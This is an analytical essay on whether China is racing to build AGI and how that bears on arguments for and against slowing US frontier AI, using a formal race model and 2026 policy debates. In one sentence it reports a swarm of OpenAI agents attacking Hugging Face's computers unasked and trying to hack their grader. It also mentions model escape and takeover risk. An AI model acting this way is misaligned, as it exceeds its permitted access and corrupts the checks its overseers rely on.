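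The official texts describe the same two agreements in different words. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists, as its seventh item, a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for "AI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American version, which establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but it doesn't appear in the Chinese list.

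Since the American term now covers AI in general, neither text shows that the two presidents negotiated about machines far more capable than people.

A more serious gap in the channel was that neither government said what counted as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 17 November, before the next round of talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If a laboratory's model escaped from a test environment, the laboratory might therefore not know whether its government was supposed to tell the other one.

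The governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Washington had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, to leave AI alone, and Trump was reluctant to add guardrails. Wang Yi gave a very different account in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said the presidents had stated that the two countries should use their respective strengths on AI "rather than guard against each other", and that fairness between them meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage".

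Wang's phrase could express fear of a decisive strategic advantage. It could also be a complaint about export controls, which China has criticized in similar language for years. Global rules would suit Beijing even without such a fear, because the country that is behind usually gains more from limits on the country ahead.

### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on remote access through foreign data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

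Bessent announced the main result on CNBC the next day. The presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. He insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The Chinese account is less specific. In the Xinhua report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI that always remains under human control. Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The report does not mention a military agreement. Xi's general principle is compatible with what Bessent described, but the evidence for the specific commitment is Bessent's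 statement. That commitment also extends the 2024 nuclear agreement to other weapons only loosely, because nobody has defined a "major" action or explained how one country could check the other's compliance.

After the new chip restrictions, Ng reports, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. A strict version of the security dilemma would predict a hostile step, so the meeting is some evidence against an automatic spiral. The evidence is not very strong, because both presidents had a trade truce to protect and because China has usually answered chip restrictions with factories and purchasing rules, which take longer to appear than a cancelled meeting.

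### Frightened racers or ordinary rivals?

Countries may well talk to each other whether or not they are racing. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building missiles. Two countries that aren't racing would still have reasons to talk, since both suffer from hackers and neither wants to mistake a software failure for an attack. The 2026 agreements would require very little of countries in either situation, because none of them limits how much computing power a company may use for training or what it may do with a model internally.

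One Chinese statement is more informative than the agreements. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. A government that was behind and feared losing a race to superintelligence would have had good reason to welcome a pause by those ahead of it. Beijing's reaction makes more sense if it doubted the danger, which would count against a race, or if it suspected that the Americans wanted to slow China down as well, which would not.

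Later actions could show more clearly whether China has decided to race. One test will be its response to the rule on remote access, which threatens the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad. A government that had decided to race would make up the loss by pooling domestic chips or dropping its objections to the H200, while one with other priorities would leave its developers with less computing power.

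What each side asks for in the talks could also show its motives. Governments that fear a rival's superintelligence should want limits on large training runs and some way to inspect data centres, since a secret violation could be fatal. Those mainly competing for markets would instead spend their time on standards, fraud and access to chips. Neither side asks for inspections in the official texts of 2026. However, diplomats may have raised the subject privately, and Beijing may think it pointless to ask an administration that rejects global rules.

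The most direct test would be for the United States to slow its own frontier development in a way that China could verify. If China was racing out of fear, it would have reason to ease off. If it was set on getting ahead, it would use the time to catch up, and if it had never been racing, it would carry on much as before. Easing chip controls would be a poorer test, because Beijing has already shown that it can interpret an offer of chips as a trap. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but Trump has so far treated a slowdown as a gift to China, so this test is the least likely of the three to take place.

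## What remains of the risk arguments if China is not racing

If the Chinese state is not hurrying toward AGI, both risk arguments lose a step, but this weakens the argument against slowing down much more than the argument from lost control. The argument from lost control requires rivals who make American developers hurry, and those rivals could be other American developers. The argument against slowing down requires a rival that Washington can't slow down by passing a law, and such a rival is hard to find within the United States. A simple model of a technology race shows how far each argument depends on China.

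### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

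A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, a measure of how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning like this is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The second team will therefore undercut the leader if

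*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can raise its safety as far as Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the second team's enmity, before the second team has a reason to undercut it. Going lower would only add to its own risk, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if that fraction is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result. The winner is therefore safer when its lead is larger or its rival's enmity is lower.

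### Which rival sets the limit

The original model gives every team the same enmity, though the paper mentions different enmities as a possible refinement. The illustration below adds that refinement, with invented numbers. An American company leads. A second American company is close behind and wouldn't much mind losing, while a Chinese project is further behind and would mind losing as much as the model allows.

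| Rival | Distance behind the leader (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Highest safety the leader can afford (Δ/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| China | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| China, if closer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The leader's safety can be no higher than the lowest limit that applies. If China is 0.3 behind, the American company sets that limit, so the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Both numbers would stay the same if China dropped out. If China is only 0.2 behind, it sets the lowest limit, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

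Now suppose an agreement or a law stops the two American companies from undercutting each other. If China is racing and is 0.3 behind, the leader's safety rises only from 0.25 to 0.3. If China isn't racing, it rises to 1, because nobody is left to undercut the leader. Whether China is racing can therefore matter very little while American companies compete freely, but a great deal once they coordinate.

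### Mistakes about the lead

The leader acts on what it believes about its rivals. If China is 0.3 behind but the leader thinks it is 0.2 behind, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2. It does the same if China isn't in the race but the leader thinks it is. The chance of disaster rises from 75 to 80 percent, even though the leader is wrong in both cases.

The opposite mistake, underestimating China, can be worse. Suppose China is 0.2 behind, but the leader thinks the gap is 0.3 and keeps its safety at 0.25. China can then win with a safety level just under 0.05, which makes a disaster about 95 percent likely. China would still prefer this to losing, because with an enmity of 1 it gets nothing from an American success. People who warn against underestimating China can therefore use the model too, provided that China is racing.

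Accurate information about capabilities doesn't always reduce the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a 50 percent chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and 67 percent if everybody knows everything. A leader that sees its lead is narrow will cut safety precautions to protect it. This result is about knowing what rivals can do, whereas learning that a supposed rival isn't racing can only increase the leader's precautions or leave them unchanged.

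None of these percentages is a forecast. Nobody can measure enmity, and the model puts capability and safety on a single scale, as if each unit of caution always reduced speed by one unit. Real precautions slow development by very different amounts. The model also assumes that one team wins outright, but a team has less reason to take risks to come first if the second-best AI is still worth having. The teams choose only once, with no regulator to restrain them and no accidents along the way to make them more careful. The model can still show which rival matters in which circumstances.

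### American companies as the rivals

The teams in the model are developers, not countries. If there are only two, one American and one Chinese, and China is not racing, the American team can be completely safe. If there are five American companies and one Chinese one, removing the Chinese team lowers the risk only slightly. With maximum enmity and known capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so it falls from 86 to 83 percent.

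The argument from lost control needs only three of the race premise's four claims to hold among American companies, because it doesn't require state backing. The companies are close to one another, with their best models often scoring within a few points on the same tests. There is also good testimony that they share a goal. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Coxon attributes the danger to the companies' conduct and doesn't mention China.

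Coxon is only one former employee, but Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar point about competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks more acute. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describing a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money as a recipe for the worst outcomes. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning this race. An industry-wide slowdown might therefore help Anthropic keep its position, which is a reason to be careful about Amodei's remedy. It is less of a reason to doubt his description of the problem, because that description reflects badly on his own industry.

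It is harder to show that American companies speed up *because of* one another. Amodei concedes in a second essay that a leading company also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence leads others to race.

Amodei replies that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out this effect, because precautions never help a team win in its model. The effect is probably real for precautions that cause little delay and attract staff or customers. It is less likely for a precaution that takes months, because a competitor could use that time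 to take the lead.

The argument from lost control therefore survives without China, though in a milder form. American companies probably mind losing to each other less than they would mind losing to a Chinese state project, which makes a race between them safer. They also answer to the same government, so if the dangerous rivalry is mostly American, most of the remedy is available within the United States. Amodei says that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, but Congress could remove that obstacle, and it could also impose the same delay on every company.

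### How long could the United States slow down?

Opponents of such a remedy say China would use the delay. Amodei takes this objection seriously. His essays are a good test of it because he wants to slow down but also thinks China must not get ahead.

He gave two reasons for slowing down in September. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. There had also been an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed a plan in three steps:

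1. Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check what it is doing. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

China limits the second step. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In the worked example, too, China becomes the binding limit once the American companies coordinate.

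Amodei's limit follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese developers continue as before. The Chinese developers catch up after 14 months. By then the Americans have made seven months' progress instead of 14, so the slowdown has gained seven months, equal to the lead they gave up.

But Chinese developers may slow down too, because they learn from American models and copy some of their methods. If their pace fell by a quarter when the American pace halved, China would take 28 months to catch up, and the slowdown would have gained 14 months. If their pace also fell by half, China would never catch up. How much time the United States can gain by slowing down therefore depends on how much of China's speed comes from following the United States, which nobody has measured.

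In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The current American lead is shorter than that, at six to eight months on the harder tests. Developers could get the extra time if export controls stretched the lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, or if Chinese developers slowed down too. If Chinese developers weren't trying to pass the Americans in the first place, the lead would no longer limit how long a slowdown could last. Amodei largely accepts the race premise, but his plan for a long slowdown would be much easier to carry out if the premise were false.

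### The proposals of November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of progress. One suggestion was a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. He said Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily and delay one large training run by six weeks.

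A day later Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published estimates of how much these measures would slow AI down. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress. The estimates are medians with a lot of uncertainty around them, and the ones for waiting periods assume that companies apply the rule to every improvement. They can be compared with the lead:

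| Slowdown | Delay to very capable AI | Within a lead of six to eight months? |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | Yes |
| 14-day waiting period throughout | About 4 weeks | Yes |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | Yes, though perhaps not within the 2 to 4 months measured on public tests |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | No |
| The slowdown Lifland thinks necessary | Many years | No |

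(For the waiting periods, "very capable" means able to do nearly all white-collar work. For the training run, Lifland estimated the arrival of dangerous capabilities.)

The United States could probably adopt the measures in the first three rows without losing its lead, even if China were racing as fast as it could. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei himself argues that the American advantage is big enough for reasonable precautions, and that Washington has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills meant to hold China back. The race premise matters for the longer slowdowns, which a determined rival could exploit.

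A short delay could still be a serious disadvantage during an intelligence explosion, when a month might bring as much progress as a year does now. But an unsafe system would also be most dangerous then, so the same assumption strengthens the arguments against both haste and delay.

Lifland doubts that the measures are enough. Making the risk very small would, Lifland thinks, take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume research only if talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

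This plan treats the race premise as a question to investigate. If China is racing, a pause of three or four months would probably leave American developers ahead, but a pause of two years might not. Deciding when talks have failed would be difficult, because a government that wanted to catch up would have good reason to keep talking.

### A gift to China?

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) responds to the September essay with the opposing case. According to Leavy, a country can win the AI race either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan threatens both routes.

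The first half of this objection holds whether or not China wants AGI. Amodei wants outsiders to inspect new models and developers to be able to withdraw dangerous ones, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Strict rules could therefore discourage American open-weight models. That would benefit Alibaba's Qwen models, which users downloaded three billion times in six months. But China already leads in open-weight models, as Leavy acknowledges, and it gained that lead without an American slowdown. The United States could lose customers and influence here, but not a race to superintelligence.

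The second half of Leavy's objection depends on the race premise. An American delay helps China reach superintelligence first only if someone in China is trying to build it and is able to. DeepSeek and Alibaba say they are trying, but they lack computing power, and the state has not pooled its chips for them. Leavy would need to show that a delay of a few months could make up for that shortage. The objection is much stronger against a pause of several years, which would give China time to build the chips.

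Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a Chinese lead would consist of. A better benchmark score doesn't build drones, train soldiers or supply factories. To be dangerous, a lead would have to produce a specific ability, such as launching cyberattacks that American defences couldn't stop, and last long enough for China to use it. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the risks of misalignment too, and fears military domination if they avoid them.

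The reaction in Beijing exposed another weakness in the plan, which was that Amodei proposed coordinating with China in the same essay that asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

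That description of the plan is accurate, and whether the combination makes sense depends on the race premise. If China is determined to race, the controls gain time that cooperation can't, but if China isn't racing, they add little safety and make an agreement harder to reach. The Straits Times reader's letter *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026) added that Amodei's hostile language could turn Western publics against cooperating.

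### If China does race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would be a mistake even if most of what its supporters believe were true. In the first part of their argument, they grant all the assumptions behind the case against slowing down, including that rivals are racing.

According to the risk arguments, AGI could cause a catastrophe in several separate ways: a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival's project, a series of shocks that together bring society down, and a gradual transfer of power to machines that do what each user wants. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of a takeover. The other dangers call for laws, treaties and new institutions, and a race doesn't leave enough time to create them.

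Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and a developer who can't stop without falling behind gains little from knowing the answer. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Winning the race may also be less valuable than it looks. A decisive advantage might require a lead of many model generations rather than one. Rivals could steal the leading model, because AI companies' security generally rates only 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can stop the most capable states. Rivals could also sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might quickly produce a huge lead, but it would reduce the chance that any human still controlled the winning system.

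Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the argument by revising the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in stages. These are the payoffs to one country:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the added risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
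| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. Holding back is the better choice against a rival who also holds back only in the last row, because of the benefits of cooperation. With the last row's payoffs, if China races with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, so holding back is better as long as *p* is below two thirds. The threshold is one third with the simpler payoffs used for the security dilemma, so the exact figure means little. But in both cases a country can reasonably hold back without being sure that its rival will.

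In every row, however, racing beats holding back against a rival who is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic because agreements and threats can change what a rival does. So their argument is strong against racing as a precaution in case China races, but incomplete if nothing could stop China from racing.

They do mention that a catastrophe such as human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which could complete the argument. If it is that much worse, the payoff of 1 for a mutual race could fall below the payoff of 0 for holding back alone, in which case a country should hold back whatever its rival does.

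*Racing to the Precipice* makes this comparison explicit. Suppose China would win with a safety level of 0.6 and the United States has an enmity of 0.5. Letting China win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3 to the United States. If American developers could win only by cutting their own safety below 0.3, they would do better to lose. With an enmity of 1, a Chinese success is worth nothing to them, and any chance of an American success is a reason to race. So even if China is certain to race, the case for racing depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one, and on how likely the race is to end with no human winner.
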